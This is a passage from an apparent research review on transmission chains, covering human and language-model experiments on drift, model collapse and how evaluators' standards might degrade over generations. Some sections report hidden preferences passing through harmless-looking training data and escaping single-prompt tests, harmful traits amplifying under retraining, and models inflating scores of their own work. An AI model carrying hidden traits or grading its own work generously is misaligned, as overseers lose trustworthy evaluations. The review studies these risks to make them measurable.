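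The experiment can't show whether the pull came from a prior. Newcomers heard the others' estimates but also watched the light themselves, so they may have been correcting the norm with their own perceptions. A judge that sees earlier verdicts and also reads the answers it is scoring is in a similar position. But the light never moved, so the boys' own perceptions were wrong too. A group that went from 18 inches to 6 had replaced a large planted error with a smaller one that people make naturally. Similarly, an evaluator chain could abandon a bad standard without arriving at a good one.

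### Procedures, advice and percentages

Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone couldn't sustain an arbitrary tradition. *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell and Eve, 2014) quotes them as saying that such a tradition has to withstand "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction". But an arbitrary norm isn't always unnatural, and in 1971 Weick and Gilfillan designed a game that separates the two properties.

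In an experiment reported by MacNeil and Sherif, three players each chose a number from 0 to 10, without communicating, and tried to make the numbers add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work, some much easier to follow than others. They assigned each starting group an easy or a difficult procedure, then replaced one player at a time over 11 generations. The groups with difficult procedures had changed to easier ones by the fourth generation. The groups with easy procedures kept them throughout, although other procedures would have been just as easy.

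The easy procedures were also arbitrary, but none was favoured over the others, so players had no reason to switch. This fits the theory, in which a chain can stay for a long time with one of several equally favoured hypotheses if the evidence distinguishes them well. Human criteria that are as natural to a model as the alternatives might therefore last through many generations of evaluators, even if the model wouldn't have come up with them itself. The difficult procedures are less encouraging, because they disappeared even though the experimenters told each newcomer what the group's procedure was. A written rubric that is hard to apply could disappear in the same way. However, the game rewarded success, so players may have dropped the difficult procedures because they kept missing the target.

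The conditions under which people learn a norm also affect how long it lasts. Mesoudi and Whiten describe a 1977 version of the light experiment in which the planted norm passed between generations more faithfully when Zucker's instructions emphasised that participants belonged to an organisation. Caldwell and Eve found that chains of people building spaghetti towers kept to a planted design for longer when they believed their payoffs were hard to predict. An evaluator might likewise give more weight to earlier verdicts if its prompt presented them as official policy.

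Another experiment in the same review compares passing on decisions with passing on advice and the reasons for it. Schotter and Sopher had successive pairs of people play a game in which both players gained only if they chose the same option, though each did better under a different one. Some pairs saw every earlier pair's choices and payoffs. Others received advice from the previous generation about what to choose and why. Players who received advice kept to one convention for long periods, broken by brief bursts of change, while the behaviour of those who saw only the history kept fluctuating. This suggests that a rubric with reasons might preserve a standard better than a set of verdicts would. However, the players had a strong motive to follow a shared convention, which an AI judge may not have.

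*Biases in cultural transmission of information about a minimal ingroup* (Woźniak, Charbonneau and Knoblich, 2026) reports the experiment that most resembles passing scores between evaluators. The researchers told 180 participants, arranged in 18 chains of ten, that they belonged to one of two imaginary villages. Participants read what percentage of each village had each of 21 traits, such as "friendly" or "lazy", then marked those percentages from memory on a line labelled only with 0% and 100%. The next participant in the chain saw the marks converted back into numbers. The starting percentages averaged 50 for positive, neutral and negative traits alike.

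If the percentages in such a chain rise or fall, the cause may be people's beliefs about the villagers or a tendency to click too far to one side. To test for this tendency, Woźniak and colleagues had thirty other people mark plain percentages on the same line. A similar check would be useful for evaluators, because an LLM judge that slightly underuses the top of a scale could start a drift regardless of what the answers say.

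### Memory, guessing and perception

A pull that comes mainly from human forgetting might be much weaker in a language model, which can reread every example in its prompt. In the experiment with lines, students had to remember the training examples. *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* suggests two ways a result like this could arise. People may remember rising lines better, so those lines survive, or they may guess a rising line when they remember nothing, and either would produce the same chains.

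Memory limits alone can change what a chain passes on. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017) asked people to study sequences and recall them one by one, then gave each person's recalled versions to the next person. The task involved no meanings or communication, but the sequences still developed statistical patterns like those of language. The researchers attribute this to people remembering sequences in chunks.

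The amoeba experiment shows that the pull toward learners' biases doesn't require forgetting, because the examples stayed on the screen. Two amoebae weren't enough to determine a species, so people relied on what seemed natural. The human experiments therefore give some reason to expect a pull toward model biases wherever the evidence doesn't fully determine a standard, but they don't show how strong it will be. Their rates of decay partly reflect human memory and perception, so they aren't a sound basis for forecasting how many generations an AI evaluator's standard will last.

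Each person in the amoeba experiment was also their own successor, and it's unclear how much this matters. *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* cites a study in which chains within one person and chains between people showed largely the same biases. In the paper's own memory experiment, however, one person's errors resembled each other more than they resembled other people's. Replacing a judge with a fresh copy of the same model falls between a chain within one person and a chain between people. The copy has the same biases, as when one person repeats a task, but it has no record of the previous round unless the developer includes one in the prompt.

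## Chains of language models without retraining

A chain of language models needs no training. A researcher gives a model a text and an instruction, passes the answer to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and repeats. The weights stay fixed and each copy starts with no memory of earlier rounds, so only text passes between generations. Every copy has the same biases, so these chains come closer than any chain of people to meeting the theorem's assumption of a shared prior. They are also cheap enough to run for hundreds of steps, whereas most of the experiments with people stopped at about ten.

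### Fifty rounds of telephone

Perez and colleagues tested six language models, all now old, in chains where each output became the next input. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. Each chain started with one of 20 texts written by people, including news articles, scientific abstracts and social media comments, and used one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. The researchers ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination of model, instruction and text, for a total of 1,800. At every step, they used software to measure the text's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length.

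One starting text was an angry comment in which a Vietnam veteran told someone that they were no friend of his. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, it was a calm note that ended the friendship for much the same reasons. After 50 rounds of "take inspiration" prompts, it was general advice about forming authentic connections. A third chain, in which each round continued the previous text, ended with a tribute to a beloved friend who had died.

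To measure the pull, Perez and colleagues fitted the straight line described earlier, $x_{\text{end}} = I + s\,x_{\text{start}}$, to the chains' starting and final values. If another 50 steps would change the final texts in the same way, the line also predicts where those texts would go next. After $k$ blocks of 50 steps, the value is

$$x_k = \ell + s^k\,(x_0 - \ell), \qquad \ell = \frac{I}{1-s}$$

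When $s$ is between −1 and 1, the distance from $\ell$ shrinks with every block. The attractor's position is $\ell$, and its strength is $1-s$, the fraction of the distance that one block removes.

For example, if difficulty is measured as the years of schooling a reader needs and the fitted line is $9 + 0.25\,x_{\text{start}}$ (the numbers are invented), the attractor is at 9/0.75, or 12 years, and its strength is 0.75. A text that starts at 20 years would be at 14 after 50 steps, 12.5 after 100 and 12.1 after 150. One that starts at 8 would be at 11 after 50 steps and 11.75 after 100.

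A pull that is strong over 50 steps can be barely noticeable in a single step. If every step in this example removed the same share of the distance, each would remove 2.7%, and the first rewrite would take the text from 20 years to 19.8. Strengths measured over different numbers of steps also aren't comparable. For example, in the pass-mark chain with sixteen examples per generation, the same pull has a strength of 0.20 over one generation and 0.89 over ten.

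The line can also be misleading. When the strength is near 1, the starting value no longer predicts the final one, but the final values may still be far apart. For example, positivity in the two Llama models' chains gathered around two separate values, and a single line could put the attractor between them, where few texts end up. As a check, Perez and colleagues estimated the attractors from the first 10 steps and compared them with the texts after 50. The texts had generally moved in the predicted direction, though the researchers judged this by eye.

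### What made the pull stronger

Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition, but their strength varied greatly. Attractors were strongest under "continue", weaker under "take inspiration" and weakest under "rephrase". The estimated difference in strength between "continue" and "rephrase" was 0.22 to 0.42.

These instructions differ in more than how much freedom they allow, so Perez and colleagues also asked Llama3-8B to rewrite texts with changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom made the attractors stronger for every property except length. The researchers suggest that length was an exception because a request for minor changes restricts changes to a text's content more than changes to its length.

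Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and the toxicity of nearly all texts quickly approached zero. Instruction training seemed to strengthen this pull, although base models without it also led to similarly low values. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. When two models took turns, the attractor often lay between the attractors each model had alone.

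In most combinations, the texts became steadily less like those from the first step as the chain went on. The ranking of models could also change. In chains from one of the texts, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but much more toxic by the ninth, so a developer who tested only single rewrites would have picked the more toxic model for a longer chain.

Changes could also be sudden. One Mistral-7B chain continuing a text about Chinese chess went from 12 hashtags to 283 in a single step. The researchers removed such hashtags before the main analysis.

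Chains of models can favour the same content as chains of people. *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023), which Perez and colleagues cite, found that model chains favoured gender stereotypes and information about threats, social life and biology. The chains also tended to preserve negative information over positive. In Perez and colleagues' own experiment, however, the freer instructions led to more positive texts than "rephrase" did, so a model's preference for good or bad news may depend on the task.

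### Translation chains and what limits the damage

None of those four properties shows whether a text is still true to the original. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested this by having models translate English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. To measure accuracy, they broke each result into claims and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check each one against the original.

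In one chain through Thai, a sum of money stayed almost the same over a hundred rounds, but what it referred to changed. In the original news story, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. In the tenth round's version, a bus was fined $50,000 because a rock fell off it. By the hundredth round, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion.

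The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are small and now old. On news articles, Llama lost accuracy roughly four times as fast when translating through Thai as through French, and Mistral roughly five times as fast. Mohamed and colleagues suspect this is because the models had seen much less Thai in training. The worst results came from chains that passed through four other languages in each round, with the two models assigned to translations at random. After ten rounds, their accuracy score was 0.054 out of 1.

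Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, reduced distortion considerably. In a smaller test using Llama, French and 30 articles, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable at a temperature near zero, but kept falling at a temperature of 1. Stricter prompts, which told the model not to add, omit or change any details, also preserved more of the original. Mohamed and colleagues call distortion unavoidable, but the low-temperature result suggests that it can stop early.

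Perez and colleagues found something similar with Llama3-8B. Higher temperatures strengthened the attractors for the instructions "rephrase" and "take inspiration" but not for "continue", perhaps because "continue" already gave the model so much freedom.

### Cycles and endless variation

A chain at low temperature may alternate between two versions of a text instead of settling on one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked several models, including GPT-4o and the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, to paraphrase a text 15 times in succession. The chains fell into a two-step cycle, in which each paraphrase resembled the text two steps earlier more than the one immediately before it. One GPT-4o-mini chain alternated between versions that began "In this way" and "In this manner".

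They measured the pattern with edit distance, the share of a text that has to change to turn it into another. They averaged this distance between paraphrases two steps apart and subtracted the average from 1, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. In English, Llama3-70B had a fairly weak cycle, at 0.60, while GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86.

This happens because the original is itself a good paraphrase of its paraphrase, so a model that has to produce something different can easily return to it. The researchers found the same pattern in other tasks that are easy to reverse, such as translation and polishing. When they told the model to avoid the previous text as well as the current one, it went into a three-step cycle.

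The cycles were hard to break. They persisted when four models took turns and when the prompt changed at random, and they survived higher temperatures until the output became nonsense. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. But these experiments generated ten candidates at each step and by default kept the most probable, much as a maximising learner does. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

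In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) directly compared the two ways of choosing words. Under greedy decoding, where a model always outputs the most probable next word, the chains soon reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

With random decoding, the chains kept producing new sentences. GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 24 to 31 different sentences in 50 rounds, depending on the source of the texts, and 104 to 163 in 500 rounds. In the last 50 of those 500 rounds, at least two-thirds of the chains still produced a sentence they had never produced before. Geng and colleagues also estimated each chain's long-run distribution from its first half. This estimate predicted the second half no better than counting how often each sentence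 had already appeared, so the chains had not settled even by then.

This is consistent with the attractors that Perez and colleagues found. Geng and colleagues counted any change of wording as a new sentence, but the wording of a text can keep changing indefinitely after properties such as its politeness or readability have settled.

A text can also lose some of its original wording before it stabilises. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B turned the sentence about the prologue into "The story commences with a prologue", then alternated between that and a version that began with "The narrative". The original "we" never came back in the rounds shown. If a zero-temperature judge repeatedly rewrote a rubric, the text might soon stabilise, but it could still differ from the first version.

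### Using a chain to read off a model's prior

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, designed chains that ask a model to infer something that can serve as a hypothesis, which the telephone experiments don't do. They told GPT-4, now an old model, a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan and gave it to GPT-4 as the age of the next man. If the model samples from its posterior, the predictions should eventually follow its prior for lifespans.

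Each task used 100 chains of 12 rounds, at a temperature of 1. Some tasks were about everyday quantities, such as the length of poems, the baking time of cakes and the reigns of pharaohs. In another task, GPT-4 was given the results of ten coin flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads. In a third kind, it was given the number of DNA fragments that switched on with and without a protein, and estimated how strongly the protein affected them. Psychologists had already used chains to estimate people's priors for all these tasks.

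GPT-4's most common values for everyday quantities matched people's, though the full distributions sometimes differed. For example, people tend to overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, and GPT-4's answers were more realistic. For coins, both people and GPT-4 ended up with most of the probability near 0% or 100% heads. The researchers had the human results only as published graphs, so they compared the two sets of results by eye.

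They also tested whether the recovered prior could predict new answers about proteins. They varied the number of DNA fragments shown to GPT-4 and compared its judgments with the predictions of Bayesian models that used different priors. For proteins that switch the gene on, predictions from the recovered prior correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, but a flat prior did almost as well, at 0.85. For proteins that switch it off, the correlation was 0.79 with the recovered prior and 0.72 with the flat prior, but the flat prior had a slightly smaller typical error. These results only modestly support the claim that the chains had found GPT-4's real prior.

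The test for convergence can also easily miss a distribution that spreads out evenly in both directions, because it mainly detects whether one set of values tends to be higher than another. Zhu and Griffiths report that the coin chains converged after one round, but the estimates visibly kept spreading toward the two extremes. An average pass rate can similarly hide a split between strict and lenient evaluators.

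Zhu and Griffiths then used the method on questions for which no human prior was available. The median date in GPT-4's answers was 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a colony on Mars. The experiment could not show whether these distributions of answers were GPT-4's priors or depended on how the questions were set up.

A developer could adapt this design to find a judge's prior for a pass mark. The judge would see a few answers marked pass or fail and estimate the pass mark used. A program would mark new answers by that estimate and show them to a fresh copy of the judge. One hundred chains of twelve rounds would take only 1,200 calls to the model. The program would apply the estimate exactly, or with a known amount of noise, but in a real chain the judge would also do the marking. Any difference between the judge's estimate and its marking would add another source of drift.

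### When the learner picks the likeliest rule

Zhu and Griffiths assume that a model answering from examples in its prompt behaves like a sampling learner. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, treat it as a maximising learner. They argue that when a copy of the same model wrote the examples under the same instructions, the next copy in effect chooses the most probable rule and answers according to it.

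This changes the prediction. A chain of sampling learners reproduces the prior, but Ren and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a long chain concentrates on a hypothesis at a peak of the prior. Their model also includes a filter that removes some hypotheses in every generation, for example by testing whether a rule solves a task. In the simplest case, the chain ends at

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_{\text{eff}}} P_0(h)$$

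where $P_0$ is the prior and $H_{\text{eff}}$ is the set of hypotheses that pass the filter. If the prior has several peaks, the chain can stop at one that isn't the highest.

Suppose a model gives a good rule a prior of 0.51 and a bad one 0.49. On its own, the model would use the bad rule almost half the time, but a long chain would hardly ever use it. With the numbers reversed, the chain would almost always use the bad rule unless the filter removed it. Ren and colleagues also note that the chain can lose a second good rule if its prior is slightly lower than the first one's. They suggest stopping the chain early or adding examples of the rule that is disappearing.

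In practice, the concentration may be incomplete. The history examiners who maximised levelled off at 95% lenient because an occasional mistake still produced a strict successor. A chain that passes on only a few noisy examples can therefore keep switching between rules, even when every learner maximises.

Ren and colleagues tested the theory with a puzzle in which certain objects turn on a light. A model sees a few combinations of objects and whether the light was on, off or undetermined, and writes down a rule for each object. It then uses those rules to produce new examples for the next copy of the model. With five objects, there are 243 possible sets of rules. Ren and colleagues report that experiments with the older models GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral-8x7B support their predictions. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* extends the framework to chains with fine-tuning.

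A model's temperature alone doesn't show which kind of learner it is, because temperature controls the choice of words. A model might always infer the same rule but express it in many ways.

### Newer models and rules they have to work out

The experiment that most closely resembles passing on a standard uses much newer models. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules, such as which settings of two dials complete an operation. Players usually fail when told nothing, but succeed almost every time when given a 300-character statement of the rules. Liu compared two setups. In one, a single model played eight rounds and remembered them all. In the other, a chain of eight copies played one round each, and each copy left a 300-character note for the next.

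All six models learned less in a chain than alone. Scores could range from 0 to 5. Over the last four rounds, GPT-6-astra averaged 4.57 alone and 4.12 in a chain, while GPT-6.1-sol averaged 4.41 alone and 3.77 in a chain. For most of the models, a chain of eight copies learned about as much as one copy did in four rounds. More capable models still lost information, but on harder games.

On the ten games where GPT-6.1-sol lost most, Liu changed one part of the chain at a time. The ordinary chain scored 1.65. When each writer could read the full record of earlier rounds before writing its note, the score rose to 3.47, although the next player still saw only 300 characters. When each player received the full record instead of a note, the score rose to 4.29, about the same as one copy playing alone. So most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. Evaluators in the pass-mark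 example likewise drifted much less when each learned from the original examples.

Changing the writer's instructions had little effect. GPT-6.1-sol scored 1.98 when told to revise the old note and 1.57 when told to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. The notes had room for the rules, but the writers hadn't worked them out. A clue that made no sense to one copy usually disappeared before a later copy could combine it with another.

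When a note by GPT-6.1-sol stated a fact correctly, the next note did too 89% of the time. At that rate, a fact would have a 31% chance of lasting through ten handovers. Players could sometimes rediscover a lost fact by playing, but a judge given only its predecessor's rubric could not. Only about 6% of the factual statements in later notes were false, but Liu found that the next note repeated these 60% of the time and corrected them 16% of the time.

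These results show how a chain can lose a rule, but they don't show that it drifts toward the models' biases. Liu recorded whether each fact was right, wrong or missing, but didn't test whether the errors tended in the same direction. Each copy also played the game, so new evidence entered at every step. In that respect, the chain resembles a series of judges who each see a few new human-labelled cases. A chain without new evidence would probably do worse.

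### From texts to standards

These experiments suggest that when a model rewrites a rubric, asking for minimal changes and using a low temperature would weaken the pull, because the model can see everything it has to preserve. These measures may help much less when a judge has to infer the standard from earlier verdicts. Liu's writers had the same difficulty, and better instructions couldn't replace the missing evidence.

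Drift in an evaluator's standard would be harder to measure. Toxicity, length and difficulty are properties of a text, and software can measure them without knowing how the text will be used, whereas a standard shows up only in the verdicts it leads to. Suppose a chain changes "deduct a mark for every unsupported claim" to "reward well-supported claims". An answer with five good claims and five invented ones could lose half its marks under the first version and do quite well under the second, even though the shorter, more positive wording might look like a harmless change of tone.

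The line-fitting method would still work if researchers measured verdicts instead of words. They could start chains from strict, moderate and lenient rubrics, have the judge at each step mark the same human-labelled answers, and compare the first and last pass rates. They would also need to compare the individual verdicts with the human labels, because the pass rate can stay steady even when the criterion changes.

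A model that judges its own work can also become more generous without any change in its standard. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) describes experiments in which models such as GPT-4 and Gemini repeatedly scored their own output and revised it in response. The models increasingly overrated their work, because their scores rose much faster than its quality. The weights were fixed, and only the work and the feedback on it passed from round to round. The revisions may have produced more of the mistakes that the model already failed to notice. If so, its scores for a fixed set of human-labelled answers would show no drift.

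## Language models retrained on their predecessors' outputs

Fine-tuning, unlike passing text through prompts, changes a model's weights. A developer takes a model already trained on a vast amount of text and trains it further on a smaller set. If an earlier model wrote that set, the two models form one step of a transmission chain, as do a reward model and the evaluator whose verdicts it learns from.

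*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes *model collapse*, the starting point for much of the recent work on these chains. Models that learn from earlier models' output first lose rare material. Later, their output has little variety or resemblance to the original data. Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose each model counts how often each word appears in a text, then writes a text of fixed length for the next model by drawing words at those frequencies. If a rare word happens to be missing from one text, no later model will use it. Eventually only one word is left, and each word's chance of being the one left equals its share of the original text.

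Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, found that random sampling explains nearly all the loss in a chain of very simple models, which use counts to predict each word from the two before it. The chain started from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and lost four in five of its rare words in twelve generations. At every generation, the losses were within three percentage points of those expected from random sampling. The chain loses information without moving toward any preferred output, because the models have no prior that could bring a lost word back.

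At each generation, Le fine-tuned a fresh copy of OPT-125m, a small language model already trained on other text. After ten generations the chain still had 59% of its rare words, more than the 33% predicted from sampling alone. Le attributes this to the original weights, which kept reintroducing rare words, much as a prior lets a learner return to a hypothesis that the data no longer support.

### Restarting from the same base model

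*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* reproduces the theorem's shared prior by fine-tuning the same base model at every generation, so only text passes down the chain. The prior corresponds to whatever the base model and the training procedure make easy to learn.

The researchers used two older models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. They mainly measured systematicity, the correlation between how similar sentences are in meaning and how similar they are in grammar. A text scores high if, for example, most sentences about someone giving something to someone follow the same grammatical pattern. Human-written text scored 0.43.

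| Chain | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, all text kept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| LLaMA-2, all text kept, very regular starting text | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| LLaMA-2, random 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| LLaMA-2, best 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Mistral, all text kept | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Mistral, best 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Without a useful filter, systematicity rose for about three generations and then fell well below where it started. The theorem doesn't predict this reversal; in the pass-mark example, the expected mark only moves toward 80. The researchers argue that the models favour simple text, and that this preference at first makes the language more regular but later removes distinctions it needs to convey meaning. The students' alien languages likewise shrank to a few words unless the experimenters filtered out ambiguous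 ones.

The chain that started from very regular text was meant to show that the early rise wasn't just the removal of noise. But its score rose by only 0.02, compared with 0.06 for ordinary text, so noise removal could still explain much of the rise. The later fall may not be inevitable for every learner. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (2026) predicts that chains of a simplified kind of neural network can settle on structured data.

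Other features of the language changed in one direction throughout. Irregular verb forms declined by 43%. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by generation 3, while the much more common "went" lasted until generation 10. Rare sentence constructions also disappeared before common ones. If chains of evaluators behave similarly, a standard's rare exceptions will probably disappear before its general rules.

The two unfiltered LLaMA-2 chains started differently but ended at nearly the same score, as they would if they were converging on a shared prior. They had not finished converging, which the researchers estimate would take until about generation 17. The published procedure has the base model write the first generation's passages before any fine-tuning. If the experiment ran that way, the starting text could influence each chain only through the prompts, which makes the similar endings less surprising.

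Only the filter that kept the best 70% of passages sustained systematicity; discarding 30% at random made no difference. A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored each passage by whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it was consistent and whether a summary could preserve its meaning. An evaluator from a different model family worked almost as well, so the effect probably didn't depend on evaluators giving higher scores to their own family's style.

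The filtered text still changed. Its systematicity ended above that of human writing, and irregular verb forms declined by 15%. The filter is an evaluator that stayed the same for all ten generations. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed evaluator can preserve some properties of a chain of writers, but it did not test what happens when each generation also replaces the evaluator.

### Traits that persist or fade

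Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found much less change. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. They trained models to show one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, hopelessness, a superstitious belief in luck, or a mystical tone they called "bliss". Each model then produced training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if any model from the fourth cycle on scored at least 15 points higher than the first model trained to show it.

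In most chains where each model learned from the previous model's answers to questions, the trait persisted or faded. Whether it grew stronger depended on very small details. A belief in luck planted with 24 examples grew stronger when each cycle used 30 or 40 answers, but one planted with 26 examples nearly vanished by the sixth cycle. Larger samples preserved traits without amplifying them, and with enough data, the bliss trait lasted for at least 20 cycles.

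The results were similar when models learned from free-form documents instead of answers. Only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. In both settings, amplification usually made the text less coherent, and one model that amplified a trait ended up repeating emojis.

Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected answers from the original. When each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, the belief in luck and bliss grew much stronger across a wide range of settings. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. The text usually remained coherent, though in some runs the sentences became very short.

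When each cycle restarted from the original model, amplification mostly disappeared. It occurred only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

### Whether the two studies conflict

One study found that retraining changes language substantially, and the other found that it usually leaves a trait unchanged or weakens it. Both results could reflect the same pull toward the base model's prior, though neither study tested this directly. If so, a planted trait fades because the base model doesn't favour it, and a larger sample delays the return to the prior, as more examples did in the pass-mark chain. If training continues from old weights, the prior can also change.

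The pass-mark example shows why the starting weights could matter. With sixteen examples per generation, evaluators that all restart from the same prior reach an expected mark of 78.9 after ten generations. If instead each evaluator's prior after the first generation is centred on its predecessor's mark, the expected mark stays at 72, because nothing pulls it further toward 80.

Now suppose that training also raises the mark by one point each generation. With restarts, the expected mark settles at 85, where this push balances the pull of the prior, but without them it keeps rising by a point per generation. Continuing from old weights therefore removes the pull back to the base model, but amplification also requires a push. DPO provides one by repeatedly favouring the latest model's answers over the original's, whereas simple imitation doesn't.

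This fits Roe and colleagues' findings that amplification did not occur when they continued document training from old weights, and that it soon levelled off in the one DPO setting where it occurred after restarts.

Another experiment also supports the idea that planted traits fade toward the base model's behavior. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, had them continue number sequences, removed any output containing words, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the rest. On questions about animals, the first models mentioned owls every time. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% by the tenth, a relative loss of about 10% per generation after the first step. The base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

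Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because an unusually large share of the first model's output passed the filter, so these rates may not be typical. But the experiment shows that a preference can last through ten generations of models trained on data that never mention it. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activations were still shifted in the direction associated with the preference. A bias could similarly pass between evaluators through scores that look harmless, and a test that uses only one prompt could miss it.

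Several findings don't fit the proposed reading. Hopelessness sometimes grew from a low level to nearly the maximum even though every cycle restarted from a base model that hardly showed it. When Roe and colleagues repeated some of these amplifying runs from the same first model, 20 of 30 amplified again with restarts and 16 of 30 with continued weights. A pull toward the base model can't explain the growth, and carrying over the weights made little difference. The runs used only tens of examples per cycle, and two extra examples could greatly change the trait's strength, so small chance differences may have had large effects. When the researchers also retrained the first model, none of the hopelessness runs amplified.

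Sample size doesn't explain the difference between the two May studies either. Bliss lasted for 20 cycles with far fewer examples, while 50,000 passages were not enough to preserve systematicity for ten generations. The reason may be that every answer in a bliss chain provides evidence of the same trait, whereas a rare grammatical construction may appear in only a few passages out of thousands. For an evaluator, the number of cases that test a particular criterion may matter more than the total.

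Roe and colleagues see the lack of amplification as mostly good news, since many of the traits they planted were harmful. In an evaluator, though, the planted trait may be the human criteria. If developers fine-tune a base model to apply criteria it doesn't already favour, then use its verdicts to train fresh copies of the same base model, they should worry that the criteria will fade.

### Continuing from old weights

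Whether continued training preserves knowledge depends on what information the models must retain. Le tested this with 2,000 fictional people who each lived in one of 50 cities. In one set of chains, 30% of each generation's training text stated the current facts and the previous model generated the rest. In later generations, models that restarted from OPT-125m gave the correct city for 19% of people, while models that continued from the previous generation's weights did so for 65%.

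When each person had a 40% chance of moving between generations, these figures fell to 12% and 28%. The continued models also named a former city for 21% of people, compared with 8% for the restarted models. An evaluator that inherits its predecessor's weights might likewise preserve human criteria better but be slower to drop old criteria when people change their minds.

The result was the opposite for rare words in research paper abstracts. Restarted models stopped getting worse at predicting these words, but continued models did not. The pass-mark example can't capture this loss, because a mark always has some value. A word can disappear completely, and a continued model no longer has the original weights to bring it back. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested one small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, and found that its continued and restarted chains had similar diversity and predictability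 after three generations.

The main finding of *Break Step* is that reusing a random seed affects how fast chains degrade. Many programs that choose words at random let researchers fix this "seed" so that they can repeat a run exactly. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, giving a batch of prompts one seed makes every answer use the same random draws, which make the same words more likely at the same positions in unrelated texts. Fine-tuning on these texts raises the probability of those words, and the same draws raise it again if the next generation uses the same seed.

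When Liu and Han used the same seed for every prompt and generation, the share of unique four-word sequences in StableLM-2-1.6B's output fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. When they changed the seed at each generation, the share ended at 0.95. When they gave every prompt a separate seed, five of the eight models they tested drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent even though their word sequences remained varied.

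An experimenter could easily mistake the repetition for a strong prior, because it would appear in every chain that used the same seed. Liu and Han found signs of the same problem in the published data from one earlier collapse experiment but didn't establish how much it affected the results. Anyone measuring evaluator drift should give each request its own seed, especially when judges write explanations that later become training data.

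### When one model writes most of the data

In practice, a new model may learn from text by several earlier ones, with one company's model supplying most of it. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, tested whether the other models would start writing like the main supplier. Eight small models from six organisations wrote a shared pool of 2,100 texts. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of each base model on the whole pool and repeated the process for five generations. The share of the pool written by one model, Phi-2, ranged from 12.5% (an equal share) to 90%.

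All eight models drifted in much the same direction. When the models contributed equally to the pool, common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. Giving Phi-2 a larger share never brought the other models closer to its writing than equal shares did. When Phi-2's share was 90%, their drift leaned somewhat toward its style, but the main effect was to slow the drift. After five generations, they had drifted about as far as the models in the equal-share pool had after two and a half.

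When Phi-2 wrote most of the pool, it drifted slowly, so it kept supplying the other models with text from an earlier stage of the same drift. Phi-2 also slowed the others' drift when it wrote half the pool, but Qwen3-1.7B didn't when it wrote the same share.

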